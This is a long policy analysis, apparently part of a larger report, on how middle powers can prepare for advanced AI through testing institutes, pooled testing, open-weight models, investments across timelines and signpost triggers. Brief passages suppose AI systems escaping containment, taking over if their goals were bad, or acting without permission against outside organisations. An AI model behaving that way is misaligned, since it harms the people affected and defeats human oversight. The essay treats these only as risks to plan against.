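Most governments have no frontier developer in their country. They can restrict how people use AI at home, but they can't inspect the company that trained a model or order it to stop. They also depend on others to tell them when something has gone wrong, as Australia did in the Medicare incident.

Even Britain, which has some of the best AI testers in the world, is in a weak position. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts September 2026 reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Britain's AI Security Institute said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute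 was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Other countries start with less access to models. Microsoft's agreements of May 2026 give American and British testers access before release, while the company planned to share priorities and testing methods with other countries' institutes, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

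### Where Europe falls short

The European Union has more money and market power than almost anyone else in this position, yet *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the EU is not adequately prepared. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and says it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

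| Area | Gap | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of what Britain's institute had; Germany has no institute | The EU's office has legal powers that Britain's lacks |
| Computing power | The EU has nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, against 75 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in China | The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers |
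| Talent | Continental Europe employed 8 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 | American politics may since have pushed some researchers to leave |
| Adoption | 13.5 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2024, from 4 per cent in Romania to 24 per cent in Denmark | Surveys don't show a clear gap with the United States |

The gap in awareness is the easiest to close. Negele and colleagues think Europe has the necessary experts and mainly lacks the political will to bring them into government. Adding computing power is much slower, because approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average. A company that applied in December 2026 would expect permission in December 2030, a year after the end of a short timeline.

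Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, ASML relies on American technology, and Europe relies on American military protection, so a threat to withhold the machines from the United States or its suppliers would be hard to carry out. The EU could more easily use access to its 440 million consumers as leverage, for example by requiring companies that sell AI there to guarantee continued access to their models.

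Negele and colleagues decline to recommend particular policies. They want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report", which an independent and politically prominent author would deliver within six months. They list options for that author to consider:

- a unit in the AI Office that follows AI progress for the rest of the EU's institutions, and testing institutes in more member states
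- rules on which services need AI under full European control and which can rely on foreign suppliers
- triggers for faster decisions, such as an AI system that works by itself on month-long tasks
- a contingency plan in case AGI arrives very quickly
- European frontier models, built alone or with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea

One proposal is for the EU to commission a report before acting, because large-scale mistakes would be expensive and it may get only a few attempts. That justifies studying a data centre programme worth hundreds of billions of euros before starting it, but not delaying the hiring of a few dozen analysts, whom the EU will need whatever the report recommends. The proposal is modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which made 383 recommendations. A year later, the EU had fully implemented 43 of them.

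### Pooled testing

Ten members share work on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its new name at a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

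The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. In the pilot, in November 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded their settings to see which choices changed the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Members divided the work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cyber tests.

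These exercises were about methods. They help a small institute produce results that others trust, but they don't give it access to models before release. The United States, the member with the most frontier developers, is also not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance, which tells third-party evaluators how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability and make results comparable (NAAIMES, 2026). A companion paper from France's institute may be more useful to a small country. According to AISI, it advises testers to first ask which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then to run light tests and investigate further only if those find something.

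Members could go further and share staff. Few small countries could hire the 60 specialists in the earlier example of a national institute, but five countries could hire 12 each. They would have to agree on who sees classified results and what happens if a member leaves. They would also need the developers' consent, and a company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to five governments.

### Becoming worth admitting

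A developer has more reason to give model access to testers who find problems its own staff miss. Britain's institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A country with 12 testers can't match that in every subject, but it could be the best at testing one.

Singapore is the clearest example. It helped lead the exercise on languages, and its institute wrote the network's paper on testing a complete AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, instead of the underlying model. Most of this work doesn't require access before release. The work could still help in negotiations, since a company that sells its model across Southeast Asia needs to know whether its safeguards work in Malay as well as in English. A country that specialises must rely on its partners for everything else, so it should choose its subject together with them.

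Besides the usual terms for testing, an access agreement should require the developer to give notice before withdrawing a product and to report serious incidents directly to the country affected. A government could ask for these terms when it buys AI for its own ministries. Even a well-written contract would not protect the country from an order like the one that shut down Fable 5, because the developer must obey its own government first.

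Governments can ask for more by acting together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) uses past cyber crises to argue that middle powers (countries with influence but not a superpower's resources) are stronger when they cooperate. In April the British minister Liz Kendall said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

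In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing of frontier AI models before release, by evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore signed, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is not binding, and without American or Chinese support, the signatories' main way to influence companies is to set conditions on what they can sell in the signatories' own markets.

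The call also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) instead proposes building testing capacity in many countries and connecting it through common standards, much as separate bodies look after different parts of the internet. Komaitis worries that governments will otherwise depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. The comparison with the internet is flawed because an AI developer loses much less by refusing to admit foreign testers than a computer network would have lost by ignoring the internet's standards and cutting itself off.

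### Sharing computers

Countries can also share computing power, and how much they need depends on what they want to do with it. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" by 2027 or 2028, with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. Negele and colleagues point out that OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million chips by the end of 2025. The European sites could support many researchers and public services but probably couldn't enable a European developer to keep up with the leading companies.

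Testing needs far less computing power. The American proposals for a national centre set aside only $5 million to $6 million a year for computing, and a handful of countries could together afford even several times that. These countries could start running downloaded models on shared machines immediately. Several members might need the same machines at once in an emergency, so they should agree on an order of priority in advance.

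### How far behind are open-weight models?

Any government can download an open-weight model, test it without permission and keep using it after its developer stops supporting it. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

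Several findings suggest that a four-month lag for open models is too optimistic for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months. The analysis acknowledges that its data are imperfect, and some private testers may have used hosting services that made open models look worse.

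A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. Developers may have even better models they haven't released, and if AI progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a bigger difference in ability.

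A four-month-old open model is good enough for training testers, practising emergency procedures and running many public services, but not for finding out what the newest closed model can do. Attackers can download open models too. In October Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A country that relies on open models therefore still has to invest in cyber defence.

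GLM and many of the other leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them or hide flaws in them. Existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models.

### Canada, Singapore and Australia

The table compares the three countries' institutes. The amounts come from government announcements, and they cover different periods and kinds of work.

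| | Canada | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | Canadian AI Safety Institute, opened November 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute, part of a university research centre | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 |
| Public money | C$50 million over five years at launch | S$50 million for the whole centre when it was founded in 2022 | A$29.9 million |
| Remit | Research on the risks of advanced AI, partly by academics outside government | Testing, safer design of models, and advice on governance | Monitor and test new AI abilities and share information about risks |

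At launch, Canada's institute had about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's current budget. The national AI strategy of June 2026 then promised more than C$200 million to be shared between the institute and three large research centres (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026). In December the government gave the institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence, days after an attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

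Canada spends far more on its AI industry. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) puts the strategy's initial funding at C$2.7 billion, while Riehl's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026) puts it at C$2.3 billion. The government is also investing up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto AI model developer, which is up to 800 times December's grant for cyber research. A programme to help businesses adopt AI will receive C$500 million over five years (BetaKit, *Feds make good on AI Strategy pledge with $500-million top-up*), ten times what the institute received at launch for the same number of years.

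Australia joined the network's exercises before it had an institute, using scientists from its national research agency and other experts. Other small countries could do the same while they decide whether they need their own institute.

None of the three governments appears to have published a plan for advanced AI that covers several timelines. Canada came closest with its one-day scenario exercise in 2025. According to Gowling WLG's summary, the AI measures in November's budget are mainly about industry and computing power. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a global AI board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, but wouldn't say whether other countries had agreed to it.

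### Should a country build its own models?

The best argument for a domestic developer is control. A foreign government can't switch off a model that a country built itself and runs on its own machines. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have no acceptable alternative to such a model. The argument gets stronger if AI begins to speed up AI research, because a country that waited might then never catch up with the leaders. A domestic industry also keeps engineers at home. In BetaKit's *Q&A*, Solomon complains that Canada grows young companies only for others to harvest them, and then loses their headquarters and intellectual property.

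The first argument against trying to build a frontier developer is cost. If past growth continues, the largest training runs will each cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to a projection that Negele and colleagues cite, and some estimates for 2030 reach hundreds of billions. Revenue to pay for them is hard to find. OpenAI's sales were running at $10 billion a year by June 2025, while Mistral, the leading European developer, expected $60 million for that year.

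A domestic model may also be worse than a free open-weight one. Negele and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Mistral's best model was 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, a longer lag than Epoch AI's average for open-weight models. The estimates use different measures and dates, so the comparison is rough. But a government that only wants protection against a cut-off could download a good open model and pay engineers to check and maintain it, for a small fraction of what a domestic model would cost.

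Money spent on testing and resilience is useful whoever builds the best model. The C$1.6 billion for Cohere would fund an institute the size of Britain's for more than ten years. The comparison is slightly unfair to Cohere, because the government will own shares it might sell at a profit. However, the government is keeping the terms of the deal secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it bought any guarantee of service in a crisis.

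The two sides are partly worried about different dangers. A domestic model helps if a foreign supplier withdraws its product, but it doesn't stop criminals from attacking a hospital with somebody else's model. Testing and resilience help protect against such attacks, and fallbacks also limit the disruption if a supplier withdraws. Most countries should therefore fund testing and resilience first. The main exception is a country that can share the cost of a model with others and needs it for work it can't entrust to a foreign supplier.

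A government can also fund research on safety instead of competing with the largest developers. Canada and Germany are jointly investing C$150 million and €100 million in LawZero, a Montréal organisation that works on safe AI. These are large sums for safety research, though they would pay for only a fraction of a frontier training run.

### What to do first on each timeline

On a short timeline, building a frontier model isn't realistic for a country that has barely started. Canada intends to secure 500 megawatts of computing power for its companies, but in November it had not decided how to finance it. It will spread another C$1 billion for research and development in AI and other sectors over six years from 2028, so most of that money would arrive after 2029. A government could instead spend 2027 signing access agreements, lending staff to Britain's institute and storing tested copies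 of open-weight models. It would also need a direct line to the main developers for reporting incidents.

Under a medium timeline, a country has time to set up a joint institute with others, share computers and become expert in one area of testing. A group of countries could also start building a model together, but they would have to decide early, because a four-year wait for permits would use up more than half of the seven years in the medium band.

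On a long timeline, domestic developers look more attractive because there is time to train researchers and build power stations. If progress stalls, developers that are behind can catch up with the leaders, but open-weight models, which are free to download, would probably catch up too. The best reasons to build models domestically would then be jobs and control of sensitive services.

Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress leaves Europe with useful capacity even if progress slows, whereas preparing for slow progress leaves it exposed if advanced AI arrives early. This is true of trained testers and agreements with allies, but much less true of a data centre, whose chips would be out of date within a few years.

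## Which investments hold their value on every timeline?

Several American organisations have published lists of investments that they think make sense no matter when advanced AI arrives. The lists are a good place to start, although none shows what a government should fund first.

### Where the published lists agree

The longest list answers a letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control its speed. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), found good evidence that companies are automating their research. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI or what harm it would do. They still propose 23 "low-regret" measures, which had to meet five criteria:

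- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse

The measures cover seven areas: transparency, state capacity, risk management, verification, resilience, America's lead over China, and diplomacy. Barely 50 people in the world work on verification, which here means technology that would let two countries check how each other's AI chips are used without revealing secrets.

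The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) has a shorter list of six policy options. The list came out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, though participants did not have to endorse it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already named four "no regret" actions in his newsletter, *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025). In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues also name investments they consider worthwhile whenever advanced AI arrives.

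| Measure | Fist and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Clark | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better information about AI progress or its effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International coordination | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plans for AI emergencies | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Computing and electricity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
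| Security at AI developers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cyber and biological defence | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the first two measures are on all four lists, and their details differ. Clark wanted governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy, while Fist and colleagues mainly want companies to disclose how far they have automated their own research. The lists also differ on who should be in charge. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a new coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, whereas Fist and colleagues would give the central role to CAISI (now called CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

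The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be, because the lists come from a small circle of people. RAND experts attended the meeting at the Capitol, and Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 468* that the IFP measures would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

The last row, cyber and biological defence, is the most surprising because only one list includes it, even though it would be useful if advanced AI never arrived. The other three lists cover AI policies, and their authors may have considered hospital backups and disease detection someone else's responsibility.

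### What each investment is worth

A reader of Delaney's blog post *What timelines to act on* asked for a table comparing specific actions across specific timelines. Below is an attempt at one for a large, wealthy country. The ratings and groupings are judgements, and they count only benefits that would arrive in time. The precise dollar figures come from American proposals, and the other costs are rough estimates.

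| Investment | Short | Medium | Long | Cost | Lead time | Possible harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fund now** | | | | | | | |
| Testing institute | Medium | High | High | $59 million to $84 million a year | 6 months to start | False reassurance | A small team can start quickly and improve with experience |
| Emergency plan and exercises | High | High | Medium | Under $5 million a year | 3 to 12 months | Officials trust an outdated plan | It is cheap and could be working in 2027 |
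| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Medium | High | Medium | A few million dollars a year | Months if voluntary, 1 to 2 years by law | Leaks of company secrets | Officials can't respond to incidents they don't know about |
| Cyber defence and fallbacks for essential services | High | High | High | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Weeks for drills, years for old systems | Disruption during upgrades | Attackers already use AI |
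| Early warning of new diseases | Low | High | High | $80 million a year | 1 to 3 years | Loss of privacy | Natural pandemics happen anyway |
| Systems for paying income support quickly | Medium | High | High | Tens of millions of dollars | 1 to 3 years | Fraud | They would also help in an ordinary recession |
| Small, highly secure data centre | Low | High | Medium | $37 million to $50 million | 2 to 4 years | Chips go out of date | Testers could study dangerous models there with less risk of escape |
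| **Bets on an early date** | | | | | | | |
| Compulsory testing before every release | High | Medium | Low | Mostly paid by developers | 1 to 4 years | Delays and political backlash | The delays are worthwhile only if dangerous models are close |
| Extreme security at AI developers | High | Medium | Low | Mostly paid by developers | 1 to 3 years | Slower research, unhappy staff | Companies may abandon strict rules if no danger appears |
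| Tighter export controls on chips and the machines that make them | High | Medium | Uncertain | Lost sales | Months | China builds its own industry sooner | A technical lead is most useful if advanced AI is close |
| **Bets on a late date** | | | | | | | |
| Verification technology | Low | High | High | Tens of millions of dollars to start | 3 years or more | False confidence in a treaty | No existing tool is mature |
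| Doctoral training | Low | Medium | High | About $10 million a year for 100 students | 4 to 6 years | Skills go out of date | The first graduates would arrive after 2029 |
| Power stations and transmission lines | Low | Medium | High | Billions of dollars | About 10 years for a line | Customers pay for unused capacity | Homes and factories could use the power if AI didn't |

All three investments in the last group take years, so a government that wants their benefits has to start early. The money achieves little if advanced AI arrives before they are finished, which makes them bets on a late arrival.

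Fist and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a more detailed version of the IFP report, gives the costs of the disease warning system and the data centre. The data centre figure is for a demonstration. A full-scale centre would cost $277 million to $345 million, so a government might build the demonstration now and decide about the full-scale one later.

Several of IFP's low-regret measures are in the other groups. Investing in verification technology is a bet on advanced AI arriving late, because no existing tool is mature. Investing in electricity is also a bet on a late arrival, because a transmission line in the United States takes about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. A line started now would open around the end of the medium band.

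Export controls may not hold their value on every timeline. Fist and colleagues say that American companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that their models are about eight months ahead. They estimate that tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 the controls may have backfired, because China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry.

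As a partial answer, Fist and colleagues propose that the United States also restrict the machines China would need to build that industry. They say existing limits on these machines have already given America a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. That is good evidence about the past few years, but it doesn't show whether Chinese engineers will still lack such machines in 2035. The controls would be most valuable on a short timeline, when a lead of even a few months could matter and China would have no time to catch up.

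### Is any investment free of regret?

Funding one sensible measure can leave too little money for another. The early-warning system for diseases would cost $80 million a year, and IFP wants $84 million for CAISI. An official with $85 million could fund only one, and would regret the choice if the country turned out to need the other.

Specialists and legislative time are limited too. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations name CAISI, and two more depend on a consortium that CAISI would help lead. CAISI has six small teams, so even with a bigger budget it would have to do some of this work years before the rest. Eight recommendations name Congress. Each measure might be low-regret by itself, but trying to do all of them at once isn't.

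The lists may also favour what is politically easy. IFP's second criterion, that a measure should barely slow the spread of AI, makes it hard for any strict rule to qualify. Participants in the Capitol meeting looked for actions that people could support without agreeing on a timeline, which tends to exclude controversial ones. Almost nobody objects to better information or more planning, but that doesn't show that these measures would do the most good.

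Clark lists three "regretful" actions that might be justified if advanced AI arrived very soon: extreme security at AI companies, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, and loud public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. Each would have drawbacks if he is wrong about the date. Strict security would slow research and make life miserable for staff, testing would make releases harder, and warnings about dangers that never appeared would make people ignore the next warning. He also fears a political backlash like the one against California's 2024 AI safety bill.

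His company would have to follow the first two rules, so he has an interest in emphasising their drawbacks. Politics has also changed since he wrote in March 2025, when some policies were regrettable mainly because they were unpopular. By November 2026 there was a bill in Congress that would have forced developers to give the government access to powerful models before release.

The most serious objection to the lists is that they may be too modest. Clark said his own no-regret actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived by 2027. Sarma and colleagues also accept that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. A government could fund everything in the first group of the table and still be unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

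IFP proposes preparing for stricter measures without adopting them yet. Under its version of pacing, officials would first work out which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to making AI safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but it doesn't claim that anything yet justifies using such a system. It leaves the thresholds for CAISI to work out, and the plan will work only if they are set in time.

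### Short timelines first, or a portfolio?

After paying for the first group, a government has to decide how much to spend on preparing for advanced AI to arrive early. The usual argument for this spending is that the harm could be severe if advanced AI comes early and the state isn't ready, whereas a state that prepares too early only has its testers sooner than it needed them.

Sarma and colleagues also give counterarguments. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument that some mistakes are worse than others could, if taken far enough, justify almost any amount of spending. It works well for testers, who do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary, and less well for compulsory testing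 or extreme security.

Ord argues that planners should accept a broad range of timelines rather than choose between short and long ones. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. He defines transformative AI as systems that double the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if their goals were bad. This definition is more demanding than that of advanced AI, so his dates should be somewhat later than those for advanced AI.

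He concludes that governments should hedge more against early arrival, because that is when they would be least prepared. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or completing a doctorate. Writing a book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will come first, so the book keeps four fifths of its expected value.

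The same calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. If a project is worthless once AI arrives, and the chance of that happening before it pays off is p, its expected value is multiplied by 1 − p. With Ord's one in five, a five-year programme is the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick one. If the chance were 60 per cent, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much. A doctoral programme that trained the teachers of the next generation might meet even that standard, but an ordinary research grant probably wouldn't.

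Multiplier's blog post *Timelines to what?* argues for concentrating on short timelines. Work aimed at a distant date is less valuable because more people will be working on the problem by then, so each contribution matters less, and because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like. Having to guess is less of a problem for a master's degree, because a graduate can adapt to whatever happens. The post also argues that people should count the time until the most important decisions about AI, which may come before the most capable systems. If countries agreed the main rules for AI in 2027, a government whose experts graduated in 2031 would have missed the negotiations even if advanced AI arrived in 2035.

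In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor distinguish how likely a timeline is from how much good an extra pound would do if it happened. They accept that short timelines get less attention and carry a higher risk of AI taking over, but argue that on a longer timeline, resources can grow before the critical period, so money invested in people and organisations now could achieve much more by then.

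If a ministry thinks a long timeline is twice as likely as a short one, its next pound should go to the short timeline only if it would do more than twice as much good there. The first few million pounds for an emergency plan probably meet that test, because most countries have so little in place. Further spending is less likely to meet it once the easy gaps are filled, which is a good reason to spread the budget across timelines.

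Much of this debate is about how individuals and charities should spend their effort, and there is less disagreement about what governments should do. Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for early arrival, and those who would put short timelines first presumably agree. A government with no plan for 2028 should therefore make one first. It should also keep funding a few slow projects, because it can't make up the lost years if advanced AI arrives late.

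### When to start the contingent measures

A government can prepare a measure now and start it when evidence arrives, though different measures need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do, even if those systems aren't on the market yet. Research and infrastructure need steady funding, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, but the systems that deliver it take years to build, so governments need to build them beforehand.

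The table gives six signposts that a government could use. The first trigger and the 50 per cent figure are adapted from examples in the RAND review. The other values are illustrative, and a government should test them against its own data.

| Signpost | Trigger | Data source | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects that AI completes alone | AI succeeds at half of the projects that would take an expert three weeks or more | Private tests | Testing institute | Review every plan that assumes a long timeline; hire contractors |
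| Share of AI research that AI automates | 25 per cent at any developer, then 50 per cent | Developers' reports, checked by outside assessors | Science ministry | At 25 per cent, send in assessors; at 50 per cent, decide on compulsory testing and stricter security |
| Ability to carry out cyber attacks | A closed model completes a simulated attack on a hospital network in 30 of 100 attempts | Tests before release | Cyber agency | Repair known flaws in hospitals within four months |
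| AI agents acting without permission | One attack on an outside organisation that the developer can't stop within a day, or three smaller incidents in six months | Developers and victims | Crisis team | Ask the developer to pause until an independent reviewer has checked the repair |
| Job losses | Benefit claims by office workers rise 25 per cent in a year while other claims stay level | Payroll and benefit records | Labour ministry | Extend income support; release money for training |
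| Slower AI progress | Scores on private tests improve at less than half the 2026 rate for a year | Testing institute and outside researchers | Finance ministry | Move money from contractors to training and research; let temporary restrictions expire |

The last row is easy to forget, but without it a government might start emergency measures every time AI advanced and never have a reason to end them. Companies would then have good reason to resist the next set.

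The RAND review seems inconsistent about triggers. Its summary recommends concrete ones, but its chapter on decisions warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Policy did not change dramatically after AI passed professional examinations or beat tests that were meant to last for years. The review concludes that thresholds are hard to set in advance, that people dispute their meaning when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances.

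That history also supports better triggers, because no government had agreed beforehand to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. A reasonable compromise would be to automate only actions that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as sending in assessors. For anything more drastic, a named minister would have to decide what to do within two weeks of the result and publish the reasons, even if the decision was to do nothing.

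### Disputed thresholds

People could reasonably disagree about whether AI has already reached the first trigger. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours. Redwood Research's estimates would adjust that to about 320 hours, or eight working weeks, on software tasks with easily checked results, but to only five to eight hours on ordinary work inside AI companies. Depending on which figure they used, officials could conclude that AI passed the trigger months ago or that it is still far from it. The rule therefore has to name the set of tasks, and somebody has to build that set before officials need to apply the rule.

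Public tests also become less useful as models improve. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and listed such tests among the indicators to monitor. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A government that had tied a trigger to FrontierMath would have needed a new test within the year.

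Forecasters can help expose these disagreements early. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 experienced forecasters judged what various test results would imply. For example, they estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. At that speed, the previous three years of improvement would fit into one. A pilot with 18 people is too small to settle the answer, but a ministry could use the same method on its own triggers. If half the panel thought a result would change nothing, the ministry should find out why before tying a law to it.

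People may find it easier to agree on a threshold before it is near. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how far AI will advance could still accept the same threshold. Someone who thinks AI will never automate most AI research loses little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

### Who supplies the numbers?

The share of AI research that AI automates is probably the most useful early indicator of which timeline we are on. It is also the indicator for which governments depend most on AI companies' data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that evidence about this automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on it.

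The figures that companies do publish are hard to compare. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, and noted that its own models made the ratings. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its median researcher, by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. That figure would rise if researchers gave agents more pointless work, and fall if OpenAI cut its prices. Neither figure directly measures how much faster research is going.

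A trigger would also give companies a reason to adjust their numbers. A developer facing new restrictions at 50 per cent might define "automated" more narrowly, while one trying to impress investors might define it more broadly. Governments can reduce the problem by setting a common definition and letting outside assessors examine the records, as METR did at Anthropic.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, could also help by requiring reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more about automation, but would keep most of this disclosure voluntary. Their approach is easier to pass, but it leaves governments relying on companies' goodwill for the best warning sign.

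### Triggers that come too late

Fist and colleagues offer several thresholds as illustrations, stressing that they are not actual proposals. Some would be crossed only once the danger was real, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or someone using AI to design and make an effective biological weapon on a small budget. These would be fine as triggers for an emergency response, but they come too late for preparation, because a bank can't replace its encryption in a week and a country can't build a disease warning system after an attack. Preparation needs an earlier sign, such as an uplift study in which a model clearly improves volunteers' laboratory work.

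The cyber trigger in the table is based on closed models for the same reason. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. That left governments about four months to strengthen defences, which they would lose by waiting for the Chinese model.

Even a well-chosen trigger may give little warning. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate, it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027. Leading a piece of work is not the same as automating it, and one company's rating is weak evidence. But if a ministry took the figure at face value, its 25 per cent trigger would have been met in August 2026 and the next would be met about six months later. In that time the ministry could send in assessors,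 but it probably couldn't pass a law on compulsory testing. The law would have to be drafted already, with only the decision to apply it left for February.

Officials also have to check the data often enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes the world in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. A monthly meeting of the six owners in the table would cost almost nothing. If they had met only every February, Anthropic's figure would have risen from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent between one meeting and the next.
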